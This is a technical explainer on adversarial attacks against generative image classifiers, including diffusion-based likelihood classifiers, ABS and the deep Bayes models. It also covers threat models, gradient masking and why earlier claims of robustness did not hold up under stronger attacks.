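# Adversarial attacks on score-based generative classifiers, and why earlier claims of robustness did not hold

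## What is a score-based generative classifier, and what is a worst-case shift?

A score-based generative classifier is an image classifier built on a diffusion model, the type of neural network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. For each possible label, the classifier computes how likely the image is as an example of that label, then picks the label with the highest likelihood. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, built one for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 95% of the test images correctly. They then slightly altered a sample of the images, choosing each alteration to cause a mistake, and the classifier mislabelled all of the altered images.

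Researchers call this kind of alteration an adversarial perturbation. Ordinary neural networks are also vulnerable to these perturbations, and generative classifiers appealed to researchers partly because they hoped such classifiers would resist them.

### Classifying by likelihood

Most image classifiers are discriminative. A network takes in an image $x$ and puts out $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given that image. A generative classifier models $p(x|y)$ instead, that is, how probability spreads over all possible images of class $y$. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into label probabilities:

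$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the prior, the frequency of label $y$ across all images. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sets it to $1/K$ for $K$ classes, which suits most benchmarks. The prior is then the same for every label, so the most probable label is the one with the highest likelihood. When some classes are more common than others, one adds $\log p(y)$ to the log-likelihood of each class $y$.

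Learning $p(x|y)$, as a generative classifier does, is harder than learning $p(y|x)$ directly. For CIFAR-10, $p(x|y)$ is a density over images of 3,072 numbers each (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values), whereas $p(y|x)$ is just ten probabilities, one per class. Zimmermann and colleagues summarise older comparisons, mostly of shallow models, as finding that generative classifiers need less data but discriminative ones do better when data is plentiful.

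A one-dimensional example shows how the rule works. The input is a single number $x$. Class A produces numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, class B from one with mean −1 and the same variance, and the two classes are equally common. The log-likelihoods are $-(x-1)^2/2$ and $-(x+1)^2/2$, plus a constant that both share, so

$$\log p(x|A) - \log p(x|B) = 2x.$$

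The classifier assigns label A when $x$ is positive and B when it is negative. At $x = 0.2$, the log-likelihood difference is 0.4 in favour of A, which Bayes' rule converts to a probability of about 60%. Shifting the input by −0.3, to −0.1, changes the difference to −0.2 and the label to B.

The model here uses the true densities, so no other classifier could beat its 84% accuracy. The label flips because the input was close to the boundary, and at −0.1 class B is the better guess. But a person looking at the altered photograph of a horse still sees a horse, so if the label changes there, the model's boundary is not where a person would put it.

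### How a diffusion model yields a likelihood

Diffusion models get at the density by way of noise. In the formulation of Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, an image drifts and picks up noise as a time variable $t$ runs from 0 to $T$:

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

The drift $f$ moves the image in a predictable way, $dw$ is an infinitesimal piece of random noise, and $g(t)$ sets its strength. This forward process has no trainable parts. Zimmermann and colleagues took over a version that Song's group had named sub-VP, in which the noisy image at time $t$ is

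$$x(t) = a(t)\,x(0) + \sigma(t)\,z, \qquad \sigma(t) = 1 - a(t)^2,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. With the usual settings the factor $a(t)$ falls from 1 at the start to about 0.007 at the end. By then the picture has lost more than 99% of its contrast, and what remains is practically pure noise, whose density $p_T$ has a simple formula.

If $p_t$ is the distribution of the noisy images at time $t$, its score function is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. The score has one component per colour value and points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. In the toy example, the score for class A is $1-x$, which is positive to the left of the mean and negative to the right, and the score for class B is $-1-x$. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2, the rate at which the evidence for A over B grows as $x$ increases. The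 score is also easier to learn than the density, because the constant that makes the density integrate to one disappears from the gradient of its logarithm.

The way to learn it is denoising. Training picks an image, a random time $t$ and a random draw of noise $z$, mixes them into $x(t)$, and adjusts a network $s_\theta$ (with weights $\theta$) to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\,\left\| s_\theta(x(t),t) + \frac{z}{\sigma(t)} \right\|^2\right],$$

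where $\lambda(t)$ weights the noise levels. The target, $-z/\sigma(t)$, is the score of the noisy image when one knows which clean image it came from. The network does not know that. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and a squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average of the target over all of them. This average equals the score of $p_t$. So a network that predicts the added noise well has learned the score function, at least with enough data and capacity, and Zimmermann's group accordingly describe the score function as an infinitesimal denoiser.

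To generate images, one starts from pure noise and runs the diffusion backwards, which requires only the score. Computing a likelihood takes one more step. Song and colleagues show that for every diffusion process there is a deterministic equation with the same distribution $p_t$ at every time, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation):

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

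The reason is a piece of bookkeeping about how densities change. Under the random process the density obeys

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(f p_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\,\nabla^2 p_t,$$

where the last term describes noise spreading probability from dense regions to sparse ones. Since $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla \log p_t$, one can fold that term into the first: the right-hand side equals $-\nabla\cdot\left[(f - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\nabla\log p_t)\,p_t\right]$. This is the equation for a fluid that flows with the velocity in the square brackets and has no randomness at all. Individual paths differ from those of the noisy process, but the crowd as a whole has the same shape at every moment.

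A deterministic flow makes the density computable, because one can follow a single image and keep track of how the space around it stretches. Replace the true score by the network and call the resulting velocity $\tilde f_\theta$. Then

$$\log p_0(x(0)) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot\tilde f_\theta(x(t),t)\,dt.$$

The first term on the right is the log-density of the end point under the simple noise distribution. The integrand is the divergence of the velocity, the sum of $\partial \tilde f_i/\partial x_i$ over all colour values $i$, which measures how fast a small volume around the image grows. The one-dimensional flow $dx/dt = cx$ provides an easy check. Over a time $T$ it stretches every interval by a factor of $e^{cT}$, so the density at the start is $e^{cT}$ times the density at the end. The integral accounts for this by adding $cT$ to the log-density.

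In practice, a numerical solver steps through the equation. Computing the divergence exactly would require 3,072 separate derivatives at each step, so Song and colleagues estimate it. They draw a random vector $v$ with mean zero and identity covariance and compute $v^\top(\nabla \tilde f_\theta)\,v$, which is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. One draw takes about as much computation as running the network once. Averaging over draws can make the error arbitrarily small, but each extra draw adds computation.

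Researchers in this field call the result an exact likelihood, but it is exact only for the distribution that the ODE defines with the learned score, which may not resemble the data. A score-based generative classifier uses this ODE density to choose its labels. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), the source of the training objective that Zimmermann's group used, distinguishes the ODE density from the density under the random reverse process, and notes that training the ODE density directly would require calling an ODE solver at every optimisation step. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that when the learned score is imperfect, a low denoising loss does not guarantee that the ODE density is close to the data density.

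Papers report likelihoods in bits per dimension: the negative log-likelihood to base 2, divided by the number of values in the image,

$$\text{bits/dim} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{3072} \quad\text{for CIFAR-10},$$

with each colour value on its usual scale of 256 steps. Lower is better. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits, and the best model of Song and colleagues reached 2.99. (They add uniform noise to the whole-number colour values first, because a continuous density makes little sense on isolated points.) The unit hides how much a small difference is worth. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension, which would hardly register in a table of results, comes to about 31 bits over a whole image, and that makes one label nearly two billion times as likely as another.

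### One likelihood per label

The obvious way to get $p(x|y)$ would be to train a separate diffusion model for each class. Zimmermann and colleagues report that this makes training very unstable and leads to considerable overfitting, since each model sees only a tenth of the data. They train a single network and give it the label as an additional input: a vector with a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere, which enters the network in the same way as the time $t$. The likelihood formula then carries a label throughout,

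$$\log p_0(x|y) = \log p_T(x_y(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot\tilde f_\theta(x_y(t),t,y)\,dt,$$

where $x_y(t)$ is the path that starts at the image and follows the velocity for label $y$. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image means solving the equation ten times, from the same starting point, along ten different paths. The highest value wins. (Later diffusion classifiers skip the ODE and compare the denoising error under each label, which is a cheaper stand-in for the likelihood.)

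This calculation can be done by hand for the toy example. With drift $f = -\tfrac12\beta(t)x$ and noise strength $g^2 = \beta(t)$, the process keeps the variance at 1 and shrinks the mean of class A from 1 towards 0 by the factor $a(t)$. The score of class A at time $t$ is $a(t)-x$, so the terms in $x$ cancel in the ODE and leave a velocity of $-\tfrac12\beta(t)a(t)$. Because this velocity is the same for every $x$, the divergence integral is zero, and the flow for class A moves every input left by 1 in the limit of a long diffusion. The flow for class B moves every input right by 1. An input at 0.2 therefore ends at −0.8 under label A and at 1.2 under label B. Leaving out the shared constant, the log-densities of these end points under a standard Gaussian are −0.32 and −0.72. Their difference is 0.4, which agrees with the formula $2x$.

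With images, a network with millions of weights computes the velocity, and stretching has a large effect, but the method is the same. Each label gives a different route from the picture to noise, and the classifier picks the label whose route has the most probable endpoint after accounting for the stretching along the way.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the attack as replacing a correctly classified image $x$ with any valid image $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the classifier gives $z$ a different label, $z$ is an adversarial example.

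The literature mostly uses two measures of distance. Let $\delta = z - x$ be the change, with colour values scaled between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the usual limit is 0.5. Zimmermann's group used these limits.

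Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A change that meets the ℓ2 limit and is spread evenly can move each value by only about 2.3/255. But the ℓ2 limit also allows an attacker to change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A classifier can therefore withstand one kind of attack and fail under the other.

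The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as knowing the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence. If the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. An attack that uses this knowledge to target a specific defence is called an adaptive attack. Without the white-box assumption, a defence could succeed only because the attacker didn't know how it worked.

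The main measure in these tests is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Images that it got wrong before the attack count as errors. Apart from sampling error, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack might find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while one working attack is enough to refute the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that few of the many proposed defences had withstood adaptive attacks.

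### Average shift and worst-case shift

Test images can differ from training images without anyone intending harm. Cameras add noise, lenses blur, and a benchmark called CIFAR-10-C collects such common corruptions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy on it reflects an average shift: what happens to the classifier under a typical corruption, drawn without regard to how the classifier works. An adversarial perturbation is a worst-case shift, the change within the stated limit that does this particular model the most harm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the quantity of interest as

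$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $L$ is a loss that is high when the model does badly on the true label $y$. For an average shift one would put a second expectation, over random $\delta$, in place of the maximum. They go on to train networks to make this worst-case loss small, a method known as adversarial training.

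In the toy example, the gap between random and worst-case shifts is modest. Without any shift, the classifier is right 84.1% of the time. Moving every input by 0.3 lowers accuracy to 83.1% if the direction is random and to 75.8% if an adversary picks it.

In high dimensions, a worst-case change can have a much larger effect than a random one of the same size. Suppose that an input has 3,072 coordinates, with class means of $+m$ and $-m$ in each. The log-likelihood difference is then $2m$ times the sum of the coordinates. Random changes of size $\epsilon$, up in some coordinates and down in others, mostly cancel and move the difference by about $2m\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$. Pushing every coordinate the same way moves it by $2m\epsilon\cdot 3072$, about 55 times as much, even though each coordinate changes by the same amount in both cases. Good results on noisy or blurred images are therefore weak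 evidence of robustness to adversarial ones, and adding random noise is a poor way to look for a classifier's weaknesses.

### Finding the worst case

Nobody can search all allowed changes to an image, so attackers climb the loss step by step. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry's group used, it repeats the update

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\right)\right).$$

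$x^k$ is the altered image after $k$ steps, starting from the original $x$ or from a random point near it. $L$ is the loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p(y|x^k)$, which grows as the true label $y$ loses probability. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed; the gradient $\nabla_x$ is taken with respect to the image, and shows for each colour value whether raising it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus one, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. Finally the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns any value that has strayed too far to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ2 norm, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain, the step follows the gradient scaled to length one instead of its signs. (The name says "descent" although the attack ascends the loss; it descends on the negative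 of it.)

Suppose PGD starts at the toy input 0.2, whose true label is A, with a limit of 0.3 and a step of 0.1. It moves to 0.1, then 0, then −0.1, where the label is B. A fourth step would reach −0.2, which is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to −0.1. For a score-based generative classifier, the only new difficulty is computing the gradient through the solution of the differential equation.

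To test how close PGD gets to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated points of this kind could exist. The conjecture fits the networks they studied, but it does not cover classifiers whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

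This failure is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but the gradients do not lead to them, so the attack fails and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that had 81% accuracy on clean images and 80% when they attacked it through the cross-entropy loss, but only 40% against their full set of attacks. The network was so confident in its labels that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero for almost every colour value. Dividing its outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, gave PGD a usable gradient again. A generative classifier that compares whole-image likelihoods could easily have the same problem, because the gaps between the likelihoods for different labels can be very large.

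Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference, and broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They traced the problem to steps without a correct derivative, randomness in the defence, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. An ODE solver that calls a network many times in sequence may have this last problem. Gradients are probably misleading if an attack that doesn't use them beats one that does, or if allowing a much larger change to the input does not raise the attacker's success.

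Athalye and colleagues repair most of the damage with two techniques. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which they took over from earlier work, deals with randomness. A single gradient of a randomised classifier reflects one draw of its random choices, so the attacker computes the gradient for many draws and follows the average:

$$\bar g = \frac{\nabla_x L_1 + \nabla_x L_2 + \dots + \nabla_x L_n}{n},$$

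where $L_j$ is the loss under the classifier's $j$-th random draw. Croce and Hein, for instance, average 20 gradients at each step when they attack randomised defences.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients when a classifier contains a step that cannot be usefully differentiated. The attacker runs the classifier unchanged to get its output, and replaces that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Many defences clean the image before classifying it. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. The approximation makes each update to the image slightly inaccurate, and the attack often needs more updates. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a defence with a random cleaning step, uses BPDA and also accounts for the randomness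 by cleaning the image many times and averaging the gradients at the cleaned copies.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is meant to measure robustness without depending on the attacker's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; the same algorithm with a loss that doesn't flatten when the outputs are rescaled; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change; and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

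AutoAttack has become the standard test of robustness. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on it, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to compare models. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly. That is a fair point about practical danger, but a claim of robustness at 8/255 is still false if the classifier fails at that size. A more serious limitation is that fixed settings cannot suit every defence. Croce and Hein themselves offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues, after breaking thirteen defences by hand, conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

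Both of these papers use the term "score-based", as is common, for attacks such as Square Attack. The "score" there is the number a classifier outputs for each class, which the attacker obtains by submitting images. It is unrelated to the gradient of a log-density, so "score-based attack" does not mean an attack on a score-based model. The name "query attack" is less likely to confuse readers.

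## Why were generative classifiers expected to be robust, and did the early evidence hold?

Researchers hoped generative classifiers would be robust because they learn something different from discriminative ones. Training a discriminative network rewards any feature that separates the training images by class, and does not constrain the output for images unlike those. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They adjusted random noise until a network rated a digit such as "one" as more than 90% probable. Both an ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry's group, which researchers then considered the only effective defence, gave confident labels to images that did not look like digits.

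A model of $p(x|y)$ has to account for more than a model of $p(y|x)$ does. If it has learned what buses look like, it can be used to check whether an image labelled "bus" contains the features of a bus. A density also has to integrate to one, so a model that gives high density to real buses has little left for other images. Changing each pixel in a photograph of a horse by a few colour steps leaves the picture almost the same. A good model of horses should therefore give it nearly the same likelihood as before, and a good model of ships should still give it a very low one, so the label should not change.

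Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tie the expectation of robustness to the "off-manifold" conjecture. Natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) in the space of all possible images, and the conjecture holds that adversarial examples lie far from it. An image's likelihood under a class is closely related to its distance from that class's surface, so a classifier that compares likelihoods should handle adversarial examples well. They also argue that if an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until a classifier with a perfect generative model labels it "dog", either the picture really is ambiguous or its likelihood as a dog is far below that of genuine dogs. In the second case, a simple threshold on the likelihood would detect it.

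The argument assumes a perfect model. A real model learns its density from training images, and the argument applies to it only if that density is also accurate a small step away from those images, in directions an attacker chooses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work with synthetic spheres had already challenged the conjecture. Around 2018, two groups ran experiments to find out whether learned densities are good enough.

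### One autoencoder per digit

Schott's group built a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits, using only images of that digit. A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector (eight numbers in ABS), and the decoder $G$ turns a latent vector back into an image. Training makes the decoder reproduce the images while keeping the latent vectors close to a standard Gaussian. Training for both maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the images.

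The encoder is an ordinary neural network, and an attacker could fool it like any other. ABS therefore uses the encoder only in training. To classify an image $x$, it searches the latent space of each digit $c$ for the vector that best explains the image:

$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2 - D(z)\right] + C.$$

The first term penalises the difference between the image and the decoder's output, and $\sigma$ sets how strict the comparison is. $D(z)$ is a penalty that grows as $z$ moves away from the centre of the Gaussian, and $C$ is a constant. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random latent vectors and then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. In effect, ABS compares the image with the closest match that each digit's decoder can produce.

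Bayes' rule alone would not stop ABS from giving confident labels to noise. The one-dimensional example with class means at +1 and −1 makes this plain. An input of 50 is absurdly unlikely under both classes, with log-likelihoods of about −1,200 and −1,300, but the difference of 100 still makes class A all but certain. ABS handles this by adding a small constant $\eta$ to every likelihood before normalising:

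$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y^*(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha\ell_c^*(x)}+\eta\right)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale factor. When all the likelihoods are tiny compared with $\eta$, the probabilities come out equal. Schott and colleagues chose $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean test images was 0.9. With this rule, they could not produce the unrecognisable but confidently labelled images that they had found for the other networks. The constant leaves the ranking of the classes alone, so it helps with noise but does nothing for the label of a slightly altered seven. They tried the same rule on ordinary networks and saw no improvement there.

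A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. Both versions label 99% of clean test images correctly.

### A distance below which the label cannot change

Because the formula uses squared error, an attacker who moves the image by a small distance can't change any decoder's error by more than that distance. One can use this limit to calculate how far the attacker must move the image to succeed.

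Let $r_y$ be the distance from the clean image to the decoder output that ABS picks for the true digit $y$. After a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\epsilon$, that same output is at most $r_y+\epsilon$ away. Let $d_c$ be the distance from the clean image to the nearest image that the decoder of some other digit $c$ can produce. After the perturbation, the nearest one is still at least $d_c-\epsilon$ away. Leaving the penalty $D$ aside, the true digit therefore stays ahead as long as $r_y+\epsilon < d_c-\epsilon$, which means

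$$\epsilon < \frac{d_c - r_y}{2}.$$

If the closest generated image of a seven is at distance 4 from the input and the closest generated image of a one is at distance 6, no change shorter than 1 can turn the label from seven to one. The bound for the input is the smallest such value over all wrong digits. Including $D$ lowers the bound somewhat, because the wrong digit might be generated from a latent vector with the smallest possible penalty.

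Schott and colleagues obtain a mean bound over the test set of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, which they compare with an earlier guarantee of 0.48 for an adversarially trained network with similar accuracy. For the ℓ∞ norm, they report a median bound of 0.06.

These figures would be strict certificates if the search always found the true minimum $d_c$. If the search misses the nearest "one", the distance it returns is too large, and so is the bound. Schott's group consider this error very small because they search a smooth space of only eight dimensions and sample it heavily first. Repeating the calculation with different random seeds changed the average by about 0.005, which is reassuring but would not reveal a region that every run missed.

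### What the attacks on ABS found

Schott's group ran about a dozen attacks to estimate how far beyond the lower bound of 0.69 an attacker would have to go. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks had found. Some attacks needed only the final label. Others transferred perturbations from a different network or estimated gradients numerically, by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changed.

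They also designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards the picture that this digit's decoder produces, and repeats until the predicted label changes. Two further searches then shrink the perturbation as far as possible.

The table shows the results Schott and colleagues report for three measures of perturbation size. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes. Each cell lists the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, followed by the robust accuracy at the stated limit.

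| Classifier | ℓ2, limit 1.5 | ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | ℓ0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounded pixels | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

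Under the ℓ2 norm, ABS is much more robust than the other models. The adversarially trained network, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, does much worse under ℓ2 and ℓ0, and under ℓ0 it does worse than the ordinary network.

The ℓ∞ column gives weaker support for generative classifiers. Attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3 leave only 8% of ABS's labels unchanged. The figure for Binary ABS is 77%, but an ordinary network that rounds its pixels reaches 64% without a generative model. Rounding explains much of this robustness. A black pixel has to rise by 0.5 before it counts as white, so rounding removes a change of 0.3 to a pixel that is fully black or white. This works on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white, and it would be of little use on colour photographs. Plain ABS's failure is also less surprising given that moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a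 change with an ℓ2 length of 8.4, several times the distance at which ABS typically fails.

The main reason to doubt the 80% is gradient masking. Schott's group acknowledge that the structure of ABS prevents the computation of gradients, which might give it an unfair advantage. Their results also show that measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. Mądry's group had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for the adversarially trained network, but a single attack that uses only the final label reduced it to 1.4. Against ABS, the purpose-built Latent Descent attack reached a median of 2.7, while a general method with numerically estimated gradients did better, at 2.4.

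The gradient is less out of reach than it seems, though. At the best latent vector $z_c$, a small change in $z$ makes no first-order difference to $\ell_c^*$, since $z_c$ is already at the maximum. Only the direct dependence on the image remains, so

$$\nabla_x \ell_c^*(x) = \frac{G_c(z_c)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The direction that most quickly favours a wrong digit $c$ over the true digit $y$ is then $G_c(z_c)-G_y(z_y)$, the difference between two decoded pictures. Latent Descent uses only the first term, so it moves towards the wrong digit's picture but not away from the true digit's. The numerical gradients approximate the whole expression, which makes the ABS evaluation more credible. An attack that follows the exact expression for many steps from many starting points would still be a stronger test than any in the table.

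### Do people agree with ABS?

Schott and colleagues emphasized how the successful perturbations looked. The altered images that fooled an ordinary network were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those that fooled ABS often resembled a digit halfway between two classes, which a person might also hesitate to classify. They supported this with example images but did not test it on people.

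Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used human judgements to compare neural networks as models of human vision. They synthesised images on which two networks disagreed as much as possible, so that at least one network had to differ from a human observer. Participants looked at hundreds of these images, along with natural ones, and judged how likely it was that each digit or object was present. On MNIST, ABS predicted their judgements best. On CIFAR-10, the best model was the Joint Energy Model, a hybrid that classifies images and also models their distribution. The study supports the idea that modelling the images brings a classifier closer to human perception. It doesn't measure robust accuracy, because the images were not worst-case perturbations of correctly labelled ones.

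ABS was hard to extend beyond digits. In 2020, An Ju and David Wagner adapted it to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, in a model called E-ABS, and reported better robustness than they got from either ABS or adversarial training. But when Schott's group tried ABS on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary experiment, it labelled only 54% of the clean images correctly, too few for a robustness test to be of much use.

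### The deep Bayes classifiers

Li and colleagues wanted something cheaper than ABS, which needs thousands of latent samples and dozens of optimisation steps for every image and label. They kept the encoder at test time and drew a few latent vectors from it. Their "deep Bayes" family includes several ways of connecting the image $x$, the label $y$ and the latent vector $z$, and the variant that did best in most of their tests, named GBZ, has the form

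$$p(x,y,z) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z).$$

Here a latent vector gives rise to an image through one decoder and to a label through another. To score a label $y$ for a given image, the encoder takes both as input and puts out a Gaussian distribution $q(z|x,y)$ over latent vectors. The classifier draws $N$ vectors from it (ten by default), gives each the score

$$s_i = \log p(x|z_i) + \log p(y|z_i) + \log p(z_i) - \log q(z_i|x,y),$$

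and combines them into $\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{s_i}\right)$, an estimate of $\log p(x,y)$. The label with the highest value wins.

The first of the four terms is, up to constants, the negative squared error between the image and its reconstruction. The second is the negative cross-entropy of the label decoder, so it is high when that decoder assigns $z_i$ to the label under consideration. The third measures how plausible the latent vector is under the Gaussian prior. The fourth corrects for drawing the vectors from the encoder rather than the prior.

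In GBZ, the label $y$ appears directly in only two of the four terms, and only one of these, $\log p(y|z_i)$, measures how well the label fits. The image decoder does not receive the label, so a wrong label can influence the reconstruction only through the latent vectors that the encoder produces for it. If those vectors hardly depend on the label, GBZ is in practice a discriminative network with some shared terms added to every score. ABS has a separate image decoder for each digit, so a wrong digit can get the highest score only if its decoder produces a convincing image.

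Li and colleagues also added detectors, which reject an input instead of labelling it. One rejects images with a low overall likelihood, and another rejects images whose likelihood is too low for the label they received. A third, which turned out to be important, uses only the classifier's output. It averages the probability vectors of training images with a given label, and rejects an input if the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its vector and that average is unusually large. Li and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector would wrongly reject 5% of clean training images.

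### The reported evidence

On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, PGD reduced GBZ's accuracy to 32.5%. The other generative variants fell below 10%, and two of the three discriminative models that Li's group built from the same parts fell to 0%. The group found a similar pattern when the models classified CIFAR-10 images as airplanes or frogs. They used only two classes because at least two of their purely generative variants labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly with all ten.

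To classify all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they took a VGG16, a standard convolutional network with 93.59% accuracy on the dataset, removed its upper layers, and trained the generative classifier on the features produced by the remaining layers. The generative classifier therefore models $\phi(x)$, the features of the image, instead of the image itself. The combination labelled about 90% of clean images correctly and resisted the tested attacks much better than the VGG16 on its own.

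Li's group checked for gradient masking in two ways. They trained substitute networks to imitate the classifier, attacked the substitutes, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the classifier itself. They also ran a query attack, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Both methods fooled the classifier less often than PGD with true gradients. On MNIST, GBZ kept 79.0% of its labels under the query attack and 29.7% under PGD. They concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

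This conclusion doesn't follow, because a query attack may do worse than PGD just because it is weak. That could easily have happened here, since the attack estimated gradients from small differences between outputs that also varied randomly.

Several of the published numbers already suggested that the attacks were too weak. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey square, which leaves the classifier with an accuracy of about 10% at best. PGD at that limit followed gradients through the whole model and left GBZ with 11.6% accuracy, roughly the same result as the grey square. An ℓ2 attack with a very low penalty on perturbation size still left two thirds of the MNIST images correctly labelled.

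Adding momentum to PGD, a small change that makes each step partly continue in the direction of the previous ones, also cut GBZ's accuracy from 32.5% to 5.6% at the limit of 0.3. With accuracy that low, the classifier could not be called robust on its own, so any remaining claim of robustness depended on the detectors, which flagged more than 90% of these successful attacks.

Li's group attacked the classifier and the detectors together. They averaged over the random latent vectors and added a penalty for being detected, with an adjustable weight. Averaging alone lowered GBZ's accuracy on MNIST from 57.4% to 35.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.2. Increasing the penalty's weight lowered the detection rate from about 91% to about 12%, but accuracy rose to 90.5%. They took this as evidence that an adversary could not defeat both parts at once, but it showed only that one particular sum of the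 two objectives was hard to optimise.

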